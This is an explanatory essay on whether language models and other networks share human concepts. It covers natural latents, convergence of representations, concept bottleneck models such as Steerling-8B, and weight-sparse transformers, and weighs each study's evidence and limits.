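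This is a fair warning against reading too much into disagreement on a similarity test, but matching two tables of numbers is not much like a conversation. The dog example works because the dog's size doesn't matter in it. If one owner asked the other for some of their dog's medicine, the difference could matter a great deal. Kabbach and Herbelot also describe how designers in the 1990s tried to build computer interfaces around words. People's agreement on which word to use for a function was only 0.07 to 0.18, which made the interfaces practically unusable.

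Researchers have also tested whether people can convey a category that their language has no word for. In *Gaps in the Lexicon Restrict Communication* (2023), speakers of English and Chinese described sets of things to a partner. Some sets had a common name only in the speaker's own language, and others only in the other language. The missing names restricted communication, even though speakers could combine as many other words as they needed.

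Speakers can also ask what the other person means, or notice from a strange reply that something has gone wrong. Someone reading the label on a model's variable can usually do neither. The ease of everyday conversation is therefore weak evidence that a fixed list of labels would work equally well for everyone.

### When a language model stands in for people

Developers increasingly use language models for labelling, including labelling the features of sparse autoencoders. Such a model would be more useful if it could also represent the variety among human readers. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tested whether language models reproduce people's conceptual diversity.

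They used two tasks. One was Marti and colleagues' similarity test. In the other, people had picked the colour they most associated with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" or "obligation", and had done so twice. Murthy and colleagues measured how far apart one person's two choices were (Δ*E*_internal) and how far apart different people's choices were (Δ*E*_population). Their measure of diversity is the average of

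|Δ*E*_internal − Δ*E*_population| / √2

If everyone had the same vague idea of the colour of obligation, one person's two answers would differ as much as answers from two different people, and the score would be close to zero. People scored 15.82 because they were more consistent with themselves than with others.

The researchers tested five pairs of open 7-billion-parameter models. One model in each pair had gone through more alignment training, which adjusts a model to preferences expressed by people or by another AI. To simulate a population, they made the models' answers more random or varied the text before the question. Some of these texts described a persona with an age, a job and a home town, and others were irrelevant or scrambled.

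No model came close to the human score on colours. On the similarity test, only a few models without the extra alignment training reached the human level. Aligned models were generally less diverse than their unaligned counterparts, with some exceptions among the Gemma models. Alignment training lowered the colour score by about 0.5 on average, which is small compared with the human score of 15.82, so it explains little of the gap between models and people. Irrelevant and scrambled text increased diversity more than personas did. People also show more diversity for politicians than for animals, but the models did not.

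The human level on the similarity test is uncertain. Murthy and colleagues put the probability that people have more than one concept at 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Marti and colleagues analyzed the same data and got a probability close to 1 for every word. If the second estimate is right, the models that seemed to match people also fell short of the human level.

All ten models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and Murthy and colleagues did not test larger ones or ask any model to label concepts. Still, their results are a reason not to treat repeated answers from a language model as a survey of readers. If a model labels a feature "graceful movement" under each of a hundred personas, that may be weak evidence of how many people would choose the same label. To find out, developers would have to ask people, preferably more than once.

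## Do humans and machines arrive at the same concepts?

Botanists and landscapers sort the same trees by different variables, so asking people which variables they use does not produce a single list. This would matter less if everyone who learned to predict the world well ended up with the same concepts. Developers could then train a capable model without specifying its variables and expect to find most of the familiar concepts inside it.

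In his natural abstraction hypothesis, the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposes that some abstractions are natural, meaning that a wide variety of minds would come to use them. An abstraction here is a short summary that keeps what matters for prediction and drops the rest. For example, a litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but someone who wants to know how warm it will feel needs little more than its temperature.

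### A theorem about two observers

Wentworth has since put part of this idea into mathematics. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who each build a probabilistic model of the same environment. Both models cover two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂. For a gas that has settled down in a closed container, these could be the exact states of the molecules in two regions some distance apart. Each agent explains the observations with their own latent variable (or set of variables), Λ. The theorem assumes that the agents make the same predictions and that each agent's latent explains all the dependence between the two observations:

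P(*X*₁, *X*₂) is the same in both models

P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) × P(*X*₂ | Λ) in each model

The second condition is called mediation. If one region of the gas is hot, the other is probably hot too, so the regions are dependent. But once you know the temperature, the positions and speeds of the molecules in one region give almost no further help in predicting the other. Temperature therefore approximately mediates between the regions.

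A variable is redundant if each observation is enough to determine it:

Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂)

Temperature also comes close to this, because either region contains enough molecules to estimate it very precisely. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable a natural latent if it is both redundant and a mediator.

Their first theorem is that any mediator determines anything redundant. If Λ mediates, then *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent once Λ is held at one value. If *R* is redundant, it can be calculated from *X*₁ alone and also from *X*₂ alone, so it must then be independent of itself. This is only possible if *R* has a single value for that value of Λ, so *R* is a function of Λ.

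If Alice uses temperature, she can be sure that some formula turns Bob's latent into the temperature, because temperature is redundant and Bob's latent mediates. This holds even if Bob has never heard of temperature and thinks about gases in an entirely different way.

The second theorem is that only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob could memorise the state of every molecule in the first region and use *X*₁ itself as his latent. This counts as a mediator because, once *X*₁ is known, *X*₂ provides no further information about it. He could also use *X*₂. If Alice wants her latent to be a function of whatever Bob might use, it must therefore be a function of *X*₁ alone and of *X*₂ alone, which is the definition of redundancy. So Alice can guarantee a translation if and only if her latent is natural. If both agents use natural latents, each latent can be translated into the other.

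The results also hold approximately. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin with an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely beforehand. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The majority result of the first batch is nearly redundant, since the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about it. The theorem implies that someone who knew the bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority result, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip.

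The guarantee also implies little about what is inside Bob's head. The Bob who memorises molecules has no variable for temperature, only a huge store of data from which someone could calculate it. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that systems with limited bandwidth will tend to represent natural latents explicitly, because a natural latent carries the least information of any mediator. This is plausible, but they offer it as an intuition, and the theorem does not cover it.

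### What the observers must agree on first

The guarantee requires the agents to make the same predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂, though they may disagree about everything else. This assumption is reasonable for two people with thermometers, but less so for a doctor and a model that detects a disease from scans in which the doctor sees nothing, because they assign different probabilities to the same observations. The concepts hardest to guess are those of machines that predict better than people, and the theorem applies to these machines only where people have learned to make the same predictions.

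Natural latents also don't always exist. Suppose two lamps are each on half the time and match nine times out of ten. The only variable that can be read with certainty from either lamp alone is a constant, because every combination of on and off sometimes occurs. A constant doesn't explain why the lamps usually match, so there is no exact natural latent. The left lamp's state is a mediator, but someone who sees only the right lamp still has 0.47 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about it. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists only if some quantity can be determined exactly from each observation alone and the observations are independent given that quantity. They expect most interesting cases to be approximate.

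The most important assumption for the choice of variables is that Alice and Bob already agree on how to divide what they observe into *X*₁ and *X*₂. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture parts that are separated in space or time, although the mathematics allows any division. Suppose we instead divide an ideal gas into the positions of all its molecules, *X*₁, and all their velocities, *X*₂. The molecules are spread evenly through the container whether it is hot or cold, so their positions reveal nothing about the temperature. The positions and velocities are also independent, so there is no dependence between them for a latent to explain. The two parts together contain the same information as before, but temperature is no longer a natural latent.

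In the example of discs that vary in size and brightness, suppose the two observations are slightly noisy photographs of the same disc. The natural latent is then size and brightness together. But the rotated mixtures *u*₁ and *u*₂ contain exactly the same information, so that pair is an equally natural latent under the theorem. We could single out size by replacing one photograph with a reading from a device that measures only size, because size would then be the only thing the two observations share. A device that measured only *u*₁ would single out *u*₁ in the same way.

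So the first agreement does contain a factorization of the observations, though not of the concepts behind them. Agreeing on this requires much less than agreeing on a list of concepts. A person can divide a container into regions without knowing what temperature is, and almost any two regions will do if they are large enough and far enough apart. People and machines that observe solid objects in space might well arrive at such divisions independently. It is less clear what the separate parts would be for a concept like fairness, or for a paragraph of text in which every sentence depends on the others.

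### Do separately trained networks converge?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) uses measurements on networks to argue for another version of the convergence idea, that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Photographs and captions correspond to the shadows, and the hypothesis is that good enough models recover the reality behind them.

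Huh and colleagues compare two networks whose activations have nothing obvious in common by checking which items each network treats as similar. They give a vision model 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and a language model the matching captions. For each item, they list its ten nearest neighbours in each model and count how many appear in both lists. For example, the overlap is high for a heron if the vision model places its picture near pictures of certain other birds and the language model places its caption near the captions of the same birds. The average share of common neighbours is called mutual nearest-neighbour overlap.

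Huh and colleagues found that language models that were better at predicting text had representations more similar to those of vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more similar to one another. Huh and colleagues suggest that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, and that larger networks are more likely to reach the best one. They acknowledge that systems with different senses may never converge completely, since touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

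*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, February 2026) showed that some of the apparent convergence came from the way similarity was measured. Many common similarity scores rise with the number of dimensions, even between unrelated representations, and larger models have more dimensions. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, so their best match is higher by chance alone.

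Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions, so that each picture was paired with a random one, and repeating the whole analysis many times, including the search for the best layers. This shows how high a score can get by chance. They set a threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed and rescaled the real score:

calibrated score = (real score − threshold) / (1 − threshold), or 0 if this is negative

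They applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before calibration, a measure called linear CKA, which compares the similarities among all the items at once, correlated at 0.86 with the language models' ability. After calibration, the correlation fell to 0.45, and scores no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. This measure is much less vulnerable to chance, because two unrelated models would share only about 1% of each item's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items, however many dimensions the models had.

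The distances to those neighbours also differed between models. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which items are near each other but not on the overall layout. This is weaker than claiming that the layouts converge, since models with the same layout must have the same neighbours but the reverse isn't true.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) argues that this contrast mixes up two questions, because nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore adds a global measure that ignores distances. It counts the links that two models share in their minimum spanning trees, where each tree is the shortest set of links that connects all 1,024 items. After calibration, this overlap was significant for all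 204 pairs of models and generally increased with model size, as neighbour overlap did.

They then gave each shared link less weight the more its length differed between the two models. The table shows how much of the original alignment remained as they made this penalty stricter. The first column gives the weight of a link whose length differs by 10%, so a lower weight means a stricter penalty.

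| Weight at a 10% difference | Alignment left, neighbours | Alignment left, spanning tree |
|---|---|---|
| 91% | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 39% | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| under 0.01% | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter test necessarily lowers scores. The advantage of larger models also shrank on both measures, which is more informative. You and colleagues conclude that models converge much more on which items are related than on how far apart the items are.

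The evidence that this extends to the global scale is weaker than it looks. A minimum spanning tree always links every item to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links are also nearest-neighbour links. This overlap may largely explain the 0.968 correlation between the two measures across model pairs.

Even the local result depends on the number of items. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) increased the collection from 1,024 items to a million and found a weaker relationship between language ability and neighbour overlap. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) attributes the fall in overlap at least partly to scale. Ten neighbours are the closest 1% of a thousand items but the closest 0.001% of a million. With a million pictures, the models would have to agree on which few herons most resemble a given heron, and a caption may not contain enough detail to determine that.

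### The same neighbours, different variables

Which of these hypotheses is right hardly matters for the choice of variables, because even complete convergence in the original, Platonic sense would leave that choice open. Suppose one network has a unit for the size of a disc and a unit for its brightness, and another has units for *u*₁ and *u*₂. A rotation leaves every distance unchanged, so the discs have the same neighbours and overall layout in both networks. Every measure above would give the two networks the highest possible score, but someone who read their units one by one would find different concepts.

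Two networks can also have the same variables but different nearest neighbours, so low overlap between their neighbours doesn't prove that they use different concepts. Suppose both networks have units for size and brightness, but the brightness unit varies over a range ten times as large in the second. Compare one disc with two others, one that differs from it by 1 in size and one that differs by 0.5 in brightness. In the first network, the disc that differs in brightness is nearer. In the second, the brightness difference becomes 5, so the disc that differs in size is nearer.

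Shared neighbours are better evidence of shared groups than of shared axes. If two models place herons close together and away from everything else, a label for that group could carry over from one model to the other, even if the models use different axes. This may be why convergence seems more convincing for concepts like "heron" or "oak" than for dimensions like "weediness", which people also disagree about.

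Even a shared group may not have a definite meaning. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) apply a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about minds. Suppose an internal state usually occurs when a dog is in view, but a horse in poor light also triggers it. Does the state represent dogs, with an occasional mistake, or does it correctly represent "dogs or dimly lit horses"? Even if two models have matching states that respond to the same horses, the match doesn't answer this question. Landau and Keren suggest examining what the rest of the system does with the state, which requires studying the network's mechanisms and not only comparing its activations with another network's.

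It is also unclear how much of the agreement comes from reality and how much from people. The vision models in these studies learned largely from photographs that people chose to take, and the language models from text that people wrote. Someone who photographs a heron and captions it "heron" has already decided what the picture is of. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but calls the Platonic interpretation unmotivated. Alignment through human data might be enough for developers who only want models to share human concepts. But it would be weak evidence that a model would share those concepts if it learned mainly from its own experiments or from instruments nobody can read directly.

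### Do natural concepts depend on the observer?

The essay *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that minds converge on the same concepts almost entirely because they are similar to begin with. A system with a black-and-white camera won't develop a concept of blue. A system with unlimited memory can store what to do in every situation and needs no abstractions.

The essay's main example is a thought experiment about a game on a six-by-six screen of black or white pixels. A player can move a cursor and flip the colour of any pixel. One player scores points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half. Another scores points for white pixels around the outer rim and black pixels in the four-by-four square in the middle. The players have the same view, controls and limited memory. The first would presumably develop the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second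 "rim" and "middle". The players' goals alone can therefore give them different concepts.

Wentworth replies in the comments that the systems need to share most of their environment, but not their senses, limitations or goals, as long as they are capable enough. Humans can't see infrared light or radio waves, but found uses for both once they had the technology. A general, capable agent will need nearly all the natural abstractions in its environment, though a weak or specialised one may use only some. This is because reasoning without them is either wrong or takes an enormous amount of computation, like simulating a gas molecule by molecule. He adds that the hypothesis would be false if general, capable agents with different goals or limitations failed to converge.

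This makes the hypothesis testable in principle, but hard to test with simple systems, because any failure to converge could mean that the systems were not general enough. The pixel game is not a counterexample on Wentworth's terms, since neither player needs any general ability. The game also doesn't produce natural latents in the theorem's sense. If the pixels start out randomly and independently black or white, those in the top half have nothing in common that a latent could explain, and the concept "top half" comes from the scoring rule. One commenter points out that if both players used the same screen, each would have reason to learn the other's concepts to predict its moves.

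That defence narrows the hypothesis. People form many of the concepts they care about, such as the landscapers' "street trees", for a particular purpose. A machine without that purpose would have little use for them except to predict people's behaviour. It could presumably learn them if it needed to, but a developer could not count on finding them among the variables the machine uses for its own work.

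Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, draws a similar line in a comment on Wentworth's post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*. He would not be surprised to find a concept of electrons inside an AI. He expects more mismatch in concepts connected with action, and the most mismatch in what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. For example, whether something is "easy to understand" depends on who is trying to understand it, and an AI that never experiences anything like effort might have no such concept. Yudkowsky also considers human values and an AI's willingness to accept correction heavily reflective.

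If Yudkowsky is right, humans and machines are least likely to converge on the concepts that a safety auditor most wants to find. Wentworth is more optimistic but gives Yudkowsky's view a probability of about 10–20%. In that case, he writes, there would be no faithful translation to find, and interpretability would offer at best weak correlations that would not generalise well. They disagree partly about which concepts an AI must share with humans. An AI that predicts people well must have some model of their values, but it need not apply the same concepts to itself.

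### Clearer at first, then alien

How well human concepts fit a model may also change as models improve. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019) reports a conjecture by Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. Olah suggested that very simple models, such as linear regressions, are easy to understand, but somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use muddled versions instead. He thought the concepts become clearer as capacity grows, and had found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the less advanced AlexNet. He expected this trend to continue until models reached roughly human level, after which their concepts would be "still crisp but now quite alien".

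Olah confirmed in the comments that this was an accurate account of his views, and added that alien concepts could still be understood. He expected abstractions that would be extremely useful once mastered, but would take more and more effort to understand. He guessed that the Go program AlphaGo already had concepts that human players lacked. Studying even ordinary image classifiers had taught him a lot about telling dog breeds apart.

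The evidence for the first half of the conjecture was thin. Daniel Filan, who reviewed the post a year later, doubted that the apparently human concepts in image classifiers were much evidence for it, because researchers did not yet know how the networks constructed them. When researchers search widely enough for the image that most strongly activates a neuron, the result often looks like nothing recognizable, which suggests that the neuron's human label is incomplete. Filan also pointed out that a concept can be easy to understand but hard to find. People are familiar with their own concepts, but neuroscientists can't identify them from the brain's wiring. Concepts in artificial networks are also hard to find because two sparse autoencoders trained on the same model can return quite different features.

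The second half of the conjecture is compatible with natural abstractions. A concept could be natural, in that any sufficiently capable mind would find it useful, before any person has thought of it. This was once true of the concept of radio waves. Wentworth's hypothesis would then give people reason to expect that they could learn the machine's concept, but not that it would be on a list they had written beforehand. If Olah is right about the trend, such a list would fit best around human level and cover fewer of the concepts models use as they improved beyond that.

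## What capability is lost by enforcing human concepts?

Developers who build a list of human concepts into a model need to know how much capability the model loses because of what the list omits. For a strict bottleneck, where the model predicts from the listed concepts alone, information theory gives a minimum for that loss.

### The price of a missing concept

Suppose a model computes concept values *C* from an input *X* and has to predict an answer *Y* from *C* alone. The usual measure of error is the log loss, −log *q*(*Y*), where *q*(*Y*) is the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. On average, no predictor that sees only *C* can have a lower log loss than *H*(*Y* | *C*), the uncertainty about *Y* that remains for someone who knows *C*. A predictor that sees the whole input can get down to *H*(*Y* | *X*). Because the model computes *C* from *X*, anyone who has *X* learns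 nothing more from *C*, so *H*(*Y* | *X*) = *H*(*Y* | *X*, *C*). The best achievable loss therefore rises by

*H*(*Y* | *C*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*) = *H*(*Y* | *C*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*, *C*) = *I*(*X*; *Y* | *C*)

This is the information about the answer that is in the input but not in the concepts. It is never negative, and it is zero if the concepts contain everything relevant.

Suppose again that the two lamps are each on half the time, independently, and the task is to say whether they differ, which is the XOR of "left on" and "right on". If the list contains only "left on", it provides none of the one bit needed to answer, so accuracy is 50%, compared with 100% when both lamps are listed. "Right on" alone would do no better, so a developer who tested candidate concepts one at a time would find that neither predicts the answer, and might leave out both.

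How much information is lost depends on the question as well as the list of concepts. A list with the single concept "lamps match" loses nothing here, but it loses a full bit if the question is whether the right lamp is on. Adding twenty concepts about the lampshades wouldn't help with either question.

Even with a complete list of concepts, a model can lose capability if the part that turns concepts into answers is too simple. With both lamps listed, the formula gives a capability loss of zero, but a linear rule, which adds up weighted concepts and compares the total with a threshold, can get at most three of the four states right. De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* that most bottleneck models apply one function, whose form is fixed in advance, to every input, and that this often fails to capture how the concepts determine the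 answer.

### Bottlenecks with short lists

Koh and colleagues reported in 2020 that their bottleneck models were competitive in accuracy with ordinary networks, both at grading knee X-rays and at identifying birds. However, both concept lists suited their tasks unusually well. The knee concepts were the radiologists' own, and majority voting had given every bird of a given species the same 112 values. As long as no two species share all their values, correct concepts identify the species with certainty, and eight well-chosen yes-or-no attributes would be enough to tell 200 species apart.

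More recent work by De Santis and colleagues examines incomplete concept lists. They replace the single function from concepts to answer with several, called experts. Each expert is a human-readable formula, such as a weighted sum, that takes only the concepts as input. A separate network, the selector, sets the weight of each expert for a given input. They report that using several experts can compensate for an incomplete list, and that with a suitable formula and number of experts, the model matches the accuracy of an opaque network.

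The lamps show how this is possible. Suppose the only listed concept is "left on" and there are two experts. One answers "they differ" when the left lamp is on, and the other does so when it is off. Each is correct for one state of the right lamp. The selector receives the photograph itself, so it can detect whether the right lamp is on and pick the correct expert, which raises accuracy from 50% to 100%. The state of the right lamp then affects the answer through the choice of expert, even though it isn't a listed concept. A person can read both experts' formulas but can't read off why the selector chose one of them.

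This route has a limited capacity. For any answer, a weighted mix of *M* experts gives at most *M* times the probability that their plain average gives, and the plain average depends only on the concepts. The selector can therefore lower the log loss by at most log₂ *M* bits relative to the plain average, which is one bit for two experts and three bits for eight. By keeping the number of experts small, developers can hold the information that bypasses the list below a small, known limit. Other designs have no such limit. De Santis and colleagues note that some concept-based models gain accuracy by letting extra information from the input leak through, which makes the concepts' meaning less clear.

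### An 8-billion-parameter test

Identifying a bird is a narrow task, whereas a language model has to predict text about anything. The largest test of human concepts in such a model is Steerling-8B, which Guide Labs described in August 2026. Its concept layer sits between the last layer of an otherwise fairly standard transformer and the output. For each position in the text, the transformer produces a vector *h* of 4,096 numbers. Two small networks turn *h* into a strength between 0 and 1 for each of 33,732 labelled concepts (*kᵢ*) and 101,196 unlabelled ones (*uⱼ*). Every concept also has its own learned direction, *Kᵢ* or *Uⱼ*, and the layer adds these up:

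*k̂* = Σ *kᵢKᵢ*  *û* = Σ *uⱼUⱼ*  *ε* = *h* − *k̂* − *û*

*h̄* = *k̂* + *û* + *ε*

The residual *ε* is the part of *h̄* that the concepts don't reproduce. The model scores each possible next token (a piece of text) with a linear function of *h̄*, so every score is exactly the sum of a labelled part, an unlabelled part and a residual part. In the final version, only the 32 strongest labelled concepts and the 128 strongest unlabelled ones contribute at each position.

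Training adds three terms to the usual prediction loss. The first rewards the model for detecting the labelled concepts. The labels apply to short passages rather than single words, so the model only has to detect a concept somewhere in the passage. If it gives a concept a strength of 0.5 at each of three positions, the probability that the concept appears at least once is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. The second term trains the unlabelled concepts to reproduce what the labelled ones leave out, and the third discourages overlap between the two sets. Training also randomly drops the residual so that the model does not rely on it too heavily.

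To measure how much the concept layer reduces capability, Madsen and colleagues trained models of many sizes with and without it. Half were autoregressive models, which predict text one token at a time from left to right. The others, like Steerling-8B, were diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens within blocks. For each type, the researchers fitted the best loss achievable with a compute budget *B* to the curve *aB*^α, where a more negative α means the loss falls faster as compute increases. A separate fit estimated the floor that the loss would approach with unlimited size and data. Losses are in nats, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.

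| Model | Exponent α | Estimated floor (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 | 1.86 |
| Autoregressive with concepts | −0.070 | 1.19 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | 2.66 |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | 1.94 |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that concepts shift the scaling exponents by a small, fixed amount and that the performance penalty does not grow with scale. This offset is in the exponents, so it does not mean that the loss is higher by a constant amount. Taken literally, the table would mean that models with concepts improve faster and eventually overtake the others, which is hard to believe because the concept layer only rearranges information that the transformer has already computed. They offer a better explanation for the steeper curves. The concept library is the same size in every model, so it makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest one but only 4% in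 Steerling-8B. The smallest models therefore do unusually badly, which makes the later improvement look steep. The floors are also very uncertain, with a 90% interval of about 0.14 to 2.47 for the diffusion model with concepts.

The comparison covers a narrower range of compute than the "three orders of magnitude" in the paper's summary. The models without concepts used 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, and those with concepts used 10¹⁹ to about 3 × 10²⁰, so the two ranges overlap only between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰. The full range reaches three orders of magnitude only if it includes Steerling-8B, which used 7.6 × 10²². Fits to the smaller models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and its actual loss was 2.72. This is a fairly good forecast of how a model with concepts scales, but it doesn't measure how much better the same model would have been without them.

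The company compared Steerling-8B with other developers' models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much compute. The table gives average percentage scores on seven tests before instruction tuning (the stage that teaches a model to follow requests) and on a partly different set of six afterwards.

| Model | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
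| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Before tuning, Steerling-8B scores about 11% below the other six models' average of 57.8, in line with the company's figure of "approximately 10%". After tuning, it scores about 26% below the other five models' average of 45.4.

It's unclear how much of either gap comes from the concepts. The other models had more compute, different data and different training methods. Guide Labs also made mistakes that had little to do with concepts, such as hiding too much of the text late in training and including too little mathematics and code. A further stage of training that corrected these raised the average on a similar set of tests by about 10 points, which is more than the 6-point gap before tuning. A fair estimate would require a comparison with an 8-billion-parameter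 model trained in the same way on the same data, but without the concept layer.

Guide Labs builds such models, so independent replication would be especially useful. All the models in the table are far smaller and weaker than the leading models of late 2026, and Madsen and colleagues discuss AI agents only as future work. So nobody yet knows how much the layer would reduce performance in frontier models or on tasks that take an agent hours.

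The forecast that the layer would be less than 1% of a frontier model also depends on the library staying the same size, but the company hopes to reach millions of concepts. Each labelled concept needs one set of 4,096 numbers to detect it and another to represent it, so a million concepts would add about 8 billion parameters to a model as wide as Steerling-8B, roughly doubling its size. Compression could reduce this increase, as it already does for the unlabelled concepts.

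### Do the human concepts do the work?

Even if the loss of capability is as small as Guide Labs believes, that would not establish that 33,732 human concepts are enough to predict text, because this design can be expected to lose little with any list of concepts, including a poor one. Since *ε* is defined as *h* − *k̂* − *û*, the three parts always add up to *h*. In normal use, the layer therefore passes on exactly the vector it received, whether the labelled concepts capture nearly all of it or nearly none.

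Madsen and colleagues tested a model with about 1.5 billion parameters without the residual. Its loss was higher from the start than that of the model with a residual, and stayed higher. On HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible of four continuations, its accuracy levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% for the model with a residual. Guessing would score 25%, so removing the residual eliminated almost half of the advantage over chance. The researchers kept the residual.

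The model without a residual still had all its unlabelled concepts. Write *K* for the labelled concept values, *U* for the unlabelled ones, *X* for the surrounding text and *Y* for the token to predict. The cost of relying on the labelled concepts alone splits into two parts:

*I*(*X*; *Y* | *K*) = *I*(*U*; *Y* | *K*) + *I*(*X*; *Y* | *K*, *U*)

The experiment is about the last term, which is what is missing even when both sets of concepts are available. The human list alone would also lose whatever the unlabelled concepts contribute, so it loses at least as much. These quantities describe the best possible predictors, and a real network may do worse for other reasons, such as training difficulties. Still, the result is evidence that the labelled concepts are not sufficient.

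The company's main evidence on the other side is that concepts account for 87.6% of Steerling-8B's predictions before instruction tuning and 89.3% after it. Madsen and colleagues calculate this share by adding up the sizes of the contributions to a token's score, ignoring their signs, and dividing the part from labelled and unlabelled concepts by the total, which also includes the residual. The share therefore doesn't show how much comes from labelled concepts alone. It can also be high when the net effect on the score comes entirely from the residual. For example, if the labelled concepts add 5 to a token's score, the unlabelled ones subtract 5, and the residual adds 1, the share is 10/11, or 91%, even though the concepts cancel out.

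In one of the company's own experiments, researchers compressed the directions of the unlabelled concepts to save memory. The share fell from about 90% to about 80%, while capability hardly changed. The human list was the same in both versions, so the difference came from how well the unlabelled concepts could capture what the list had missed.

Another experiment varied how well the labelled concepts matched their labels. A language model rated, from 1 to 5, how well the tokens that each concept promotes fit its name. The rating reached about 3.7 when training continued to replace the model's own concept values with the correct labels half the time, but stalled near 2.6 when the researchers phased this out. Capability was the same either way, which is encouraging for developers who want accurate labels. It also means they can infer little from a model's capability about how well its labelled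 concepts match their labels.

A direct test would remove both the unlabelled concepts and the residual, retrain the model, and measure how much capability it loses. Repeating the test with longer lists of human concepts would show how quickly that loss shrinks. Until then, the results support the narrower conclusion that developers can attach a large human vocabulary to a language model without much harm, as long as information can also travel outside that vocabulary.

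### Sparsity without a vocabulary

A network trained under a structural constraint such as sparsity can, in principle, develop whatever variables it needs, so it avoids losing capability to a missing concept. It still loses some capability because it has to compute with fewer connections or fewer active neurons.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do it when the activations of everything else were replaced with their averages. At the same overall loss, the circuits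 were about 16 times smaller in sparse models than in ordinary ones.

The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has opened, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions, then uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and the second's to copy its type to the end of the string. Nobody specified these two variables in advance, but people could easily name them once the network had learned them.

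The researchers predicted a mistake by reading another circuit. The model estimated how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. A long list should therefore dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets, which is what happened. Long lists caused the same mistake in ordinary models of similar ability. These examples are favourable because the researchers chose three tasks whose circuits looked simple and spent about a day on each. Circuits for harder tasks spread concepts over several nodes that also did other things.

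Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, for both training and use, as ordinary models of comparable capability. Better methods might reduce some of this waste, such as neurons that stop responding during training. But the researchers expect that networks with scattered nonzero weights will never approach the efficiency of ordinary ones, and they consider it infeasible to train frontier models this way. They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. But larger sparse models combined capability and readability better than smaller ones, which Barez and colleagues see as a possible path to models with more of both.

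A later study of these models, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in an ordinary model. This strengthens the evidence that sparsity makes models more interpretable, but it does not change how much capability is lost.

Limiting how many neurons are active at once sacrifices less capability. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) did this in a five-layer model trained on simple children's stories. Each layer had 8,192 neurons in its main processing block, and only the eight most active could pass on a signal for each token. A language model wrote a description of each of 100 neurons, then used it to predict which new passages would activate that neuron. Its predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons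 in an ordinary model with the same loss. Random guessing would score 50%.

Across 35 models, the loss was roughly proportional to

*M*^(−0.038) × *N*^(−0.015)

where *M* is the width of the processing block and *N* is the number of neurons allowed to be active. Cutting *N* from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the block 2.3 times as wide brings it back down. Korznikov and colleagues take this as a sign that very sparse models may not have to sacrifice performance. The comparison with no limit at all is less flattering, since the ordinary model with the same loss had a block only one eighth as wide. It's also a long way from children's stories to a frontier model. All 35 models started from the same random seed, so the experiment doesn't reveal whether another run would produce the same neurons.

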